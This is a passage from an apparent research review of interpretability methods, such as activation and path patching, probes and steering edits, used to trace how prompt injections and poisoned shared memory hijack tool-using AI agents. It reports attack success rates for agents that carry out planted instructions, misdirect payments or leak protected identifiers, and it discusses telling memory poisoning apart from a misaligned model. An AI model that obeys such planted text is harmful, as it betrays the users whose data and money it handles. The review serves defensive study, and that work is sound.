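Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap with two simple circuits in which components A and B feed an output. In an AND circuit, the output is 1 only if both components are in their original state, while in an OR circuit it is 1 if at least one of them is.

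| | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring A alone (PIE) | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of corrupting A alone (NIE) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction (INT) | 1 | −1 |

A is part of both circuits, but each experiment fails to detect it in one of them. Restoring A tests whether its state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting A tests whether that state is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

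Results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, whereas patching with activations from an Italian translation locates those that store the language. A component that handles both prompts the same way won't show up, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

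### A route around every component

The residual stream carries information past each layer through a skip connection, so when an investigator patches one attention head, later layers receive the patched output along with everything that bypassed that head.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) studies when such an arrangement makes it impossible to isolate one route. In one example, AZT, an AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. To find out how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, a researcher must use pneumonia's with-AZT value where it affects survival directly and its without-AZT value where it leads to antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story.

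They proved that even a complete set of experiments cannot determine an effect of this kind. Put in terms of the AZT example, their proof compares two populations in which one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. In one population, AZT prevents pneumonia in a third of patients and causes it in everyone else. In the other, it causes pneumonia in a third and makes no difference to the rest. No trial can tell them apart, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the requirement for avoiding this problem as a rule that each arrow leaving the cause can have only one treatment value.

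In a transformer, the residual stream entering a layer is a recanting witness. Isolating the route through one head requires the stream to have its original value where the head reads it and its corrupted value where it bypasses the head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the transformer architecture makes this true of every component.

Medical researchers still have to make stronger assumptions to estimate such effects, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains. Researchers with full access to a model can avoid the problem by running both prompts, recording the stream each time and using each value where they need it. The obstacle in the proof is that nobody can observe which kind of patient they are dealing with, and a single pass through a transformer has no such hidden variable.

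This solution may not extend to an agent's whole run. The email case also has a recanting witness, the attachment that the assistant opened only because of the planted line.

### Patching one path at a time

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change what one head sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They use the example of a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a skip connection around each:

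$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Path patching gives each appearance its own copy:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

An investigator can now change $x_3$ alone and see what the path through both layers contributes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this contribution is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect, calculated for a deterministic network.

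As an invented example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, and let the input change from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 12. Changing only $x_3$ raises it by 4, and changing only $x_2$, $x_1$ or $x_0$ raises it by 1, 2 and 1 respectively. These effects add up to 8. The other 4 appears only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ change together, because $f_1$ squares the sum of $x_2$ and $f_0(x_3)$. If an investigator starts with everything changed and sets only $x_3$ back, the output falls by 8. Path patching therefore overcomes the recanting witness but doesn't remove this interaction, so the effect it measures for the path through both layers is 4 or 8, depending on the state of the other paths.

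Path patching can also distinguish arrangements that look identical when researchers patch whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component A that could affect the output only through B, or could affect it directly while B reads from A and amplifies the signal. For an injection, path patching could help investigators distinguish a head that transmits the planted instruction from one that only strengthens it.

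GPT-2 small has too many paths to test them all. At each layer, a signal can pass through any of 12 heads or skip them, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, before counting the different words the signal can come from. Researchers have to guess which paths matter and test the guess. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction, in which a model continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. In a two-layer model, the simplest published explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the relevant heads' effect on the model's errors. Adding paths that carry information about the same words through other heads raised this to 48.6%.

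### How much the direction of patching matters

Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every head in several models by denoising and by noising, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
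| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | "She" becomes "he" | 0.603 |
| Completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three random names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with random names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how similar in meaning the two prompts are. The number of changed words is only a rough guide to this similarity, since changing one pronoun lowered agreement far more than making one noun plural.

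The next table illustrates the disagreement with individual heads. It gives their average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 IOI sentences, with random names in the corrupted prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
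| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |

L9H9 is the most important of the model's 144 heads when measured by denoising, but it ranks twelfth when measured by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that one of the main name movers harms performance. L8H6 ranks 133rd by denoising and first by noising.

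#### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found one reason for negative interactions when they removed all three name movers at once. The model's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The researchers had expected the model to fail. They labelled eight of these other heads "backup name movers". Corrupting a head that has a backup makes that head look unimportant, much as leave-one-out attribution makes each of two identical injections look harmless.

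Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when models recall facts: after researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found partial compensation for many heads in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in the Hydra experiments at about 70%, which would leave the measured effect of disabling a component visible but much smaller than the component's actual contribution.

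A negative interaction doesn't identify the backup, or even establish that a particular group of heads has one. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and all four have negative interactions. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers hardly changed how much three of the four mattered. In contrast, the noising effect of L10H2, which has only a small interaction, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the removal.

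#### Heads that matter only in combination

Corrupting L5H5, by contrast, removes information about which name appears twice, and the model's lead falls by 1.082. Restoring it in a prompt with random names does almost nothing. The restored head can signal which position to avoid, but neither Mary nor John is in that prompt, so the name movers have no correct name to copy. All nine heads that detect repetition rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising.

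When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but the noising ranking leaves L5H5 and three related heads out of the top 26. A name still repeats in that prompt, so patching barely tests how the model detects repetition. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they have found the whole mechanism.

Effects also fail to add up when researchers patch several heads at once. For a set of components $\mathcal{C}$, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

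$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} NIE(M) + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\ |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2} xINT(\mathcal{T})$$

where $Y(\mathcal{C})$ is the outcome on the original prompt with every component in $\mathcal{C}$ corrupted. There is one cross-interaction term, $xINT$, for every group of two or more components. With 26 heads, that makes about 67 million terms. For a pair, the term is the effect of corrupting both minus the two separate effects. In the year task, corrupting the second MLP alone lowered the model's score by 0.374 and corrupting the third alone lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

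The IOI circuit has a much larger cross-interaction. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowers it by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. As a share of what all the heads contribute, the circuit's contribution would be 129%.

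### Why distant contexts allow large interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in a component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the outcome. Then

$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

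The double bars denote size, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describe how sharply $\Psi$ curves. The maximum is over the region between the four combinations of component and bypass.

The interaction is a difference between two differences. Noising measures the effect of the component's change when the bypass has its original value, and denoising measures the effect of the same change when the bypass has its corrupted value. If $\Psi$ has a constant slope, the two effects are equal and the interaction is zero. They can differ only if the slope changes between the two bypass values, and curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. In the small network above, the curve $z^2$ has a second derivative of 2, the output of $f_0$ changes by 2, and the skip connection around it changes by 1, so the interaction is $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$, as before.

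The interaction also disappears if the component or its bypass is the same for both prompts, which helps explain why Vig and colleagues could treat it as negligible for heads in sentences that differed by one pronoun. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on artificial transformers compiled from short programs, whose circuits they know exactly. In 99 of the 129 programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked, the interaction was practically zero everywhere, so a method could do well on such a benchmark and still fail on a trained model.

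None of these experiments involved injections, so applying their results to injections is an inference. An email with a planted instruction differs from the same email without it by at least a sentence, and the instruction introduces a new goal. The two contexts will probably produce quite different states in many components and in the routes around them. The bound then allows large interactions, but they may not occur, because the model may respond almost linearly in the relevant region. Until someone measures the interaction, an investigator shouldn't assume that a head's score would be similar if the patching went in the other direction.

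Patching the entire residual stream at the last word before a tool call wouldn't avoid the difficulty. All information at that position passes through the stream, but attention heads in later layers can still read the planted line at its own position.

An investigator could make the interaction smaller by choosing more similar contexts, for example by changing only the account number in the planted line. But the model may obey the line in both versions. Patching would then find the components that carry the number and miss those that made the model obey. Replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length would keep the contexts aligned and still test obedience, but the contexts would differ more.

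### What an investigator could do with the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use the interaction as a diagnostic rather than try to eliminate it. Measuring it for a single component takes only four runs, one on each prompt without patching and one on each prompt with the component patched. Anyone who has patched in both directions already has these runs.

If the interaction is close to zero, patching in either direction gives about the same result, and an investigator can report one effect. That effect still applies only to the chosen pair of prompts, as the swapped-names example shows.

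When the interaction is large and negative, a component may matter even if corrupting it alone did little. In an injection case, several heads might each be able to transmit the attacker's instruction, so the attack would still work if a developer disabled one of them. The investigator should then corrupt heads in groups and check whether the remaining ones begin to matter more.

When the interaction is large and positive, blocking the component may prevent the harm, but the component can't produce it alone. The email case is an example. The patched state rarely leads to a misdirected payment when the planted line is absent from the text, so it would be a mistake to call that state the place where the model "decided" to send the money. A useful next step would be to restore that state together with others until the payment returns, which would identify what else the payment depends on.

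The interaction's sign is a poor guide to the kind of dependence. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, although the first group helps the model and the second hurts it. The two groups also respond in opposite ways when researchers corrupt the S-inhibition heads. The repetition detectors help less, because the heads that use their signal are corrupted, while the negative name movers do less harm.

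Averages can also mislead someone investigating a single incident. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across sentences was larger than its average. These sentences all came from a few templates, and agents' transcripts are far more varied. An investigator should therefore patch the transcript of the incident first, then patch others to see whether the same components matter there. If a component has a similar effect across many contexts, including some without an injection, that is some evidence of a disposition. If the effect appears only with one injected line, the investigator has learned how that injection worked but little about what the model would do without it.

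## Hijacked agents in AgentDojo: patching states during an injection

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues patched the internal states of models that choose and call tools, including during attacks in AgentDojo. The GPT-2 experiments had involved neither tools nor attackers. Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, and repeated some tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether a model's internal state distinguishes an instruction from data, and whether editing the state along that distinction changes what the model does next.

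### Reading whether text is an instruction or data

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal state. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on prompts like the "Calculate 24 plus 76" example, where the same words are a command in one prompt and text to summarize in another. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the input, just before the model writes its action.

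Such a probe could score well by detecting only formatting, such as quotation marks if data usually appeared in them. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues combined 60 commands, six families of wording, two roles (instruction or data) and two formats (plain or quoted) into 1,440 prompts. The strictest test reversed the link between role and format found in the training prompts, so a probe that relied on format would fail.

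The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the strictest test, the probe scored 0.924 for Qwen and 0.918 for Llama. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, punctuation and position, scored 0.508.

Formatting therefore doesn't explain the result, but the upcoming task might. When the command is only text to summarize, the model is about to write a summary, and a probe at the last token could be detecting that plan rather than any record of the command's status. Also, all the prompts were user messages, so the test doesn't show whether a model keeps track of which text came from someone other than the user.

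Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this more directly. They trained probes on identical passages of web text under each of five role labels (system, user, the model's reasoning, its replies and tool output), so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to real user messages labelled as tool output. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. How the text sounded affected the models' states much more than its label did.

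In the email case, the model may have mistaken the supplier's line for a request from the user. To test whether such confusion predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues placed the same command, to upload a private file, inside 212 different framings. They measured how strongly the command registered as user text and whether the agent obeyed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user-text scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

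A framing could raise the probe's score and the rate of obedience through separate mechanisms. For instance, a claim to speak for the user might give the model a reason to comply regardless of what the probe detects. That claim can't be the whole explanation, because higher scores also predicted success among framings that all made it. But Ye and colleagues varied only the text, and testing whether the internal state carries the framing's influence requires changing the state itself.

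### Patching a single direction

Yu and colleagues computed what they call the role direction by subtracting the average state for data from the average state for instructions and scaling the result to length 1. They tested it on 100 pairs of requests, each with one request for the weather and one for a calculation. For each pair, they ran the model on the calculation request and patched in all or part of the state from the weather request at the last token.

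With $h$ for the state from the calculation request, $h^D$ for the state from the weather request and $d$ for the role direction, the two partial patches are

$$h'_{role} = h + dd^\top(h^D - h) \qquad h'_{rest} = h + (I - dd^\top)(h^D - h)$$

The first transfers only the coordinate along the role direction, and the second transfers everything else. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched from the calculator to the weather tool.

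| Layer | Full state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The role direction has a remarkably large effect for one dimension out of several thousand. Yu and colleagues emphasize the gap between the layers where a probe can read the role and those where editing it works. In an easier test, a probe on the same model was already perfect at layer 4.

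But patching the full state before layer 18 also changed nothing, so the failure of early patches isn't specific to role. This is probably because attention heads in later layers can still attend to the original request at its own position, which undoes an early patch. The gap may indicate when the choice of tool reaches the last token, rather than when the model starts to use role information.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents only role. The weather request and the calculation request are both genuine instructions, so a coordinate that represented only role should have about the same value in both, and swapping it should have little effect. The large effect suggests that the direction also carries information about which tool to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to this direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

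### Swapping states between attack runs

For the attack tests, Yu and colleagues paired runs from AgentDojo's Slack tasks that had the same user task and the same surrounding tool output. In the hijacked run of each pair, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, while in the resisting run it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. The researchers then swapped the two runs' full states at the last token before the action.

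At layer 20, inserting a hijacked state into resisting runs raised their attack success rate (ASR) to 65.4%, and inserting a resisting state into hijacked runs lowered their ASR to 15.2%. Other interventions had much less effect on resisting runs. The ASR was 5.6% with a random direction, 6.1% with a random state from the same layer, and 7.5% with a patch at a different position.

Yu and colleagues sorted the runs by outcome, so the unpatched rates should be close to 0% and 100%. On that assumption, inserting the hijacked state adds about 65 percentage points and removing it subtracts about 85, so the interaction is about 20 points. That is a much smaller share of the total than in the constructed email case, where the interaction was 0.60 out of 0.78.

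The state at layer 20 can therefore change the action. But a full swap carries over every difference between the two runs, including any decision the model has already made. In the weather test, the state at this layer was enough to determine the choice of tool. A hijacked state may likewise already contain the decision to message the attacker, and patching it in would then reproduce the action regardless of what led to that decision. A state from a model that leaked files unprompted might have the same effect.

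Both runs in each pair contained an injection, one that worked and one that failed, so the swap can't show what the agent would have done without any planted text. An investigator could instead patch in a state from a run on a clean inbox, but would still need ordinary counterfactual runs to measure how often the harm occurs without the injection.

### Where an edit works

Yu and colleagues also tried edits that don't need a state from another run. They subtracted the average resisting state from the average hijacked state in a set of training runs, which gave an "attack direction", and used it to edit new runs:

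$$h' = h - \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; h \cdot d - \mu)\, d$$

Here $d$ is the attack direction, $\mu$ is the average position of harmless prompts along it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit pushes back any state that is further along the direction than the harmless average and leaves other states unchanged. The next table gives the ASR over 96 runs for each model, by where the researchers applied the edit.

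| Position of the edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The planted text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The result for the planted text matters most for attribution. Most of the attacks failed even though the words stayed in the context and only the model's representation of them changed. This is evidence that much of the attacks' influence passed through those token positions. The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks, because the edit does nothing to a state at or below the harmless average, and many random tokens may have been in that range.

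#### Longer runs

On Qwen, a single edit at the last token worked better at layer 20 than at layer 24, with an ASR of 31.3% compared with 54.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from longer runs. In runs of three or more steps, the ASR was 38.6% with the edit at layer 20 and 84.1% at layer 24. In one-step runs, the rates were 22.5% and 25.0%, respectively.

Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the overall ASR back down to 32.3%, and editing it at both layers 20 and 22 gave 27.1%. The model may recover the planted instruction from positions that a single edit leaves unchanged. Attention to the markers around the tool output rose between layers 20 and 24, which fits this explanation, but Yu and colleagues did not identify the components responsible. If an investigator edits one position in a long run and the harmful action still occurs, the planted text may still have caused it.

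#### Transfer to other kinds of attack

The role direction from the controlled prompts had almost no effect on real attack runs. Over 240 Slack attacks, it changed the attack success rate from 34.6% to 33.8%, about as much as a random direction did. An attack direction computed from other Slack runs reduced the rate to 21.2%. This counts against the simple account that a hijacked model treats data as instructions, at least as this direction measures it.

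Attack directions did not transfer well either. Editing with a direction from Slack runs barely lowered the ASR in AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, from 31.2% to 30.5%. Directions computed from labelled text rather than from attack runs were just as specific. One based on the difference between trusted and untrusted memory text reduced the ASR of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%, but one based on instructions and data in synthetic tool outputs left it nearly unchanged. When attackers adapted to a fixed direction on Llama, the edit did not lower the ASR, which was 26.3% before and 27.4% after.

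The probe, by contrast, barely depended on the channel (the kind of source the text came from). When Yu and colleagues removed the part of the state that identified the channel, the probe's score fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A probe can therefore detect a distinction across channels even though no single edit works in all of them. An investigator who finds an edit that works for one injection has learned about that kind of attack. A general internal switch for obeying planted text would have been better evidence of a disposition, but these experiments did not find one.

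### Patches that open unused routes

Even an edit that reliably changes the action may work by a route that the model did not use in the original run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

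The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ could change the output, but it is always zero. Only $h_3$ transmits the input's effect to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and an investigator patches from a run where it is 5, along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch splits this difference evenly between the two units. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch worked by activating $h_2$, which is 0 in every normal run, and left $h_3$ unchanged. From the output alone, the investigator might mistakenly conclude that this direction normally carries the input to the output.

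Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-2 small chose between two names. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching reduced the lead by only 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after a similar removal, reducing the lead by 140.7% before and 127.5% after. They advise researchers to patch at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and to confirm a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

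Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to $h_3$, the unit Makelov and colleagues treat as the true route. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5, but removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output reduces it to 1.8. A correct explanation can therefore fail the check. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the lead is large for a single component, since several components usually contribute to an answer.

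Wu and colleagues are right that the check isn't decisive, and Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of axes. But no input to that network produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$, regardless of the axes chosen. This matters because an investigation is meant to establish what happened in a run that nobody patched.

#### States outside the normal range

Patching experiments often produce states outside the model's normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three popular methods and found that all of them did this. One of the methods shifts a state along the average difference between two groups, and Yu and colleagues used the same kind of difference to compute their directions.

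Grant and colleagues use a small constructed network to show how such a shift can mislead. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the researchers add the average difference between the classes to a B input. The network then answers A, as expected, but for one of the two B inputs it does so only because the patch switches on a unit that stays off for every natural input of either class. When they move the patched state back into the normal range for class A, the patch no longer changes the answer.

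A state outside the normal range is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. Otherwise, it may activate routes that the model never normally uses, or change the model's behaviour in one context but have no visible effect in another. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their patched states depart from natural ones and test them in varied contexts. They also added a penalty for unnatural states to the search for a direction, which reduced the departure in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the patches less accurate. They caution that patches with a smaller departure may still activate unused routes.

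These concerns apply more to some of the injection experiments than to others. In Yu and colleagues' weather test, patching the full residual stream state had a larger effect than patching the role direction alone. In the GPT-2 case, patching one direction had an effect that patching the whole layer did not. A dormant route like the one in GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to explain the weather result. The swaps between attack runs used states that had occurred naturally, although in a different context.

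Edits along an attack direction provide weaker evidence. In the larger AgentDojo tests, $\lambda$ was 32, so a state one unit above the harmless average ended up 31 units below it. An attack could fail because the edit removed the injection's influence or because it pushed the model into a state it would never normally enter. Agents completed harmless tasks almost as often as before, so the edit doesn't just break the model, but this doesn't show how the attack had influenced the model. Yu and colleagues note the same limitation in their role patches, which show that the model is sensitive to the direction but don't establish how it uses that direction without intervention.

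### Tracing an injected call backwards

To build an attribution graph, researchers approximate a model's computation with "features", units that ideally respond to recognizable things such as a topic or a phrase. They then trace an action back to the features that contributed to it. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, in simulated cases where one tool's output contains an instruction to call another tool.

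In one case, changing some features at the last token led the model to ask the user whether it should carry out the planted instruction, instead of calling the tool. But the researchers couldn't interpret the most influential of these features. When they traced the influence further back, it led mainly to a legitimate tool call earlier in the conversation and much less to the planted text, so the model may have been partly repeating a pattern. Repetition can't be the full explanation, because all 544 prompts in the set had the same structure and many of the attacks failed.

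A counterfactual run could test this hypothesis. An investigator could keep the planted text, present the same information without the earlier tool call, and see whether the harmful call becomes rarer. If it does, the planted text and the earlier call both contributed, and removing either might have prevented the harm.

Small details of format also mattered. The ASR fell sharply when Zenity Labs put the tool's output under its own role label instead of inside the assistant's text. In another case, the model obeyed an instruction to deposit money but became cautious when the researchers added a harmless "title" field to the tool output. With the field present, a feature that promotes the word "I", which often starts a refusal, became much more active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model made the deposit again.

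The researchers couldn't find out how the title activated the feature, because tracing it back led to "error nodes", which stand for computation that the approximation doesn't capture. Even so, anyone who reruns an incident needs to reproduce the exact format the model received, since a missing field could change the outcome and make the planted text look more or less important than it was.

### Evidence from larger models

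Yu and colleagues patched only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also tested attacks and probes on a compressed 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how vulnerable a model is. Ye and colleagues ran their role probes on models with up to 120 billion parameters but did no patching.

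Qwen3.5-27B is the largest model with evidence from internal interventions. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the planted text in this model's middle-to-late layers was much higher in successful injections than in failed ones, and three kinds of intervention supported a causal role for that attention. These results broadly agree with the late-layer effects in the smaller models, although blocking attention to a text is a different experiment from patching the state before an action.

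The mechanisms may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. Zenity Labs found that an injection was more likely to succeed against Qwen3-1.7B if it named the tool the agent should use. Its security testers had seen the opposite in a leading closed model, where naming the tool made the model more likely to treat the injection as suspect.

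## Poisoned shared memory mistaken for a misaligned model

The injections in AgentDojo take effect during the task in which the agent reads them. An agent with lasting memory can read a planted document in one session and still act on it months later. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies such attacks and argues that an organization will blame the model, retrain it and leave the document in place, so the harm will return. As evidence that this already happens, the paper cites Microsoft's finding that 31 companies were poisoning the memories of AI assistants. But those companies were the attackers, so the finding doesn't show how victims respond.

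### One document, many sessions

In the system they built, three agents share a store of documents. One agent retrieves company policies, another summarizes the obligations in them, and the last writes a report for executives. For each query, the software retrieves the three documents closest in meaning to it, and after each session it saves the agents' outputs to the same store. The attacker uploads a single document that reads like company policy. It leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data protection rules prohibit in such reports.

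Ahad and colleagues wrote or generated 70 such documents, ran the agents with and without each one, and took the difference in leak rate as the document's total effect. Across the 65 documents that met their criteria, this effect averaged 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and between 0.51 and 0.64 for four smaller open models. For 59 of the 65, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

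They excluded the other five documents because gpt-oss-20b disclosed the identifier just as often without them. In those cases, the leak reflected the model's own disposition. Both causes therefore occur in this system, and running the agents on a clean store was enough to tell them apart.

The measured rate of harm depends on the method. A text search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of outputs, while a count that included a judge model's verdicts gave 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues say that many outputs convey the identifier without using its exact name, so most of the measured harm depends on the judge model's verdicts being correct.

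They also followed 14 of the most effective documents over 20 sessions with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a leak had fallen to 19% of its starting level and stayed there. With clean memory, the share rose slightly.

The document can cause a later leak directly, when the software retrieves it again, or indirectly, when the software retrieves a report that an agent wrote under its influence. *MemoryDojo* (2026) calls these routes persistence and propagation. Once propagation has begun, a test that deletes the document from the current store misses any influence that comes through the agents' reports, much as AttriGuard misses influence through past actions. To measure the total effect, investigators need a copy of the store from before the upload.

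### Asking a language model to read the log

Ahad and colleagues took 64 leaks that the documents had caused and tested whether three standard methods would trace each leak to its document. The methods come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each method, a language model reads the log of a failed run.

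| Method | How the language model reads the log | Answers in the 64 memory cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole log | 32 "memory", 32 "model" | 0.500 |
| Binary search | Repeatedly picks the half that contains the mistake | 64 "model misalignment" | 0 |
| Step-by-step | Judges each step in turn until it finds a mistake | 64 "memory_ambiguous" | 0 |

Binary search only asks a language model to choose between halves of a log, without rerunning anything, though Ahad and colleagues call it "log-counterfactual". They compare the scores with a baseline of 0.535, the accuracy of the all-at-once method on Who&When.

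That baseline comes from a different task. The original methods identify the agent that made the decisive error and the step at which it happened, and they never output "memory" or "model". Ahad and colleagues don't describe how they changed the prompts or converted the answers. An accuracy of 53.5% is good when choosing among several agents, where random guessing scored 29% or less, but it is close to chance when there are two options. The all-at-once method's score of 50.0% is only about two cases below 53.5%. Binary search averaged about 40.5% on Who&When, so 53.5% was the wrong baseline for that method even on the original task.

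The reported p-value for binary search, $p = 5.21 \times 10^{-22}$, is $0.465^{64}$, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy would get 64 independent cases wrong. The result is certainly not bad luck, but it doesn't show that memory attacks mislead the method, because all 64 cases had the same true cause. Without reading the log, a method that always answered "model" would score zero and one that always answered "memory" would score 100%. A fair test would have included leaks by a model that really was misaligned.

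"The model" is also a doubtful category. In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The leak would not have happened if the reporting agent had left out the identifier, so naming that agent is correct under this definition. But that doesn't show the model is misaligned, because an agent can make the decisive error by following a false policy. The category would be fair if it meant that the model would have leaked the identifier even with a clean store, but the log of a single poisoned run cannot establish that.

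### The indistinguishability theorem

Ahad and colleagues use a theorem to argue that these methods were bound to fail. The theorem states that any sequence of logs from agents with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned model with clean memory. They conclude that no audit of the model can tell the two situations apart, whether it uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), activation analysis or retraining.

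The proof compares a poisoned system with a misaligned one. In the poisoned system, the agents leak because they retrieve the planted document $m^*$. In the misaligned system, a harmless filler $m_\varnothing$ takes the document's place, and training has made one or more agents leak at the same rate. The log of session $t$ contains

$$L^t = (R_i^t,\; O_i^t,\; \hat{O}^t,\; \text{filter verdicts})$$

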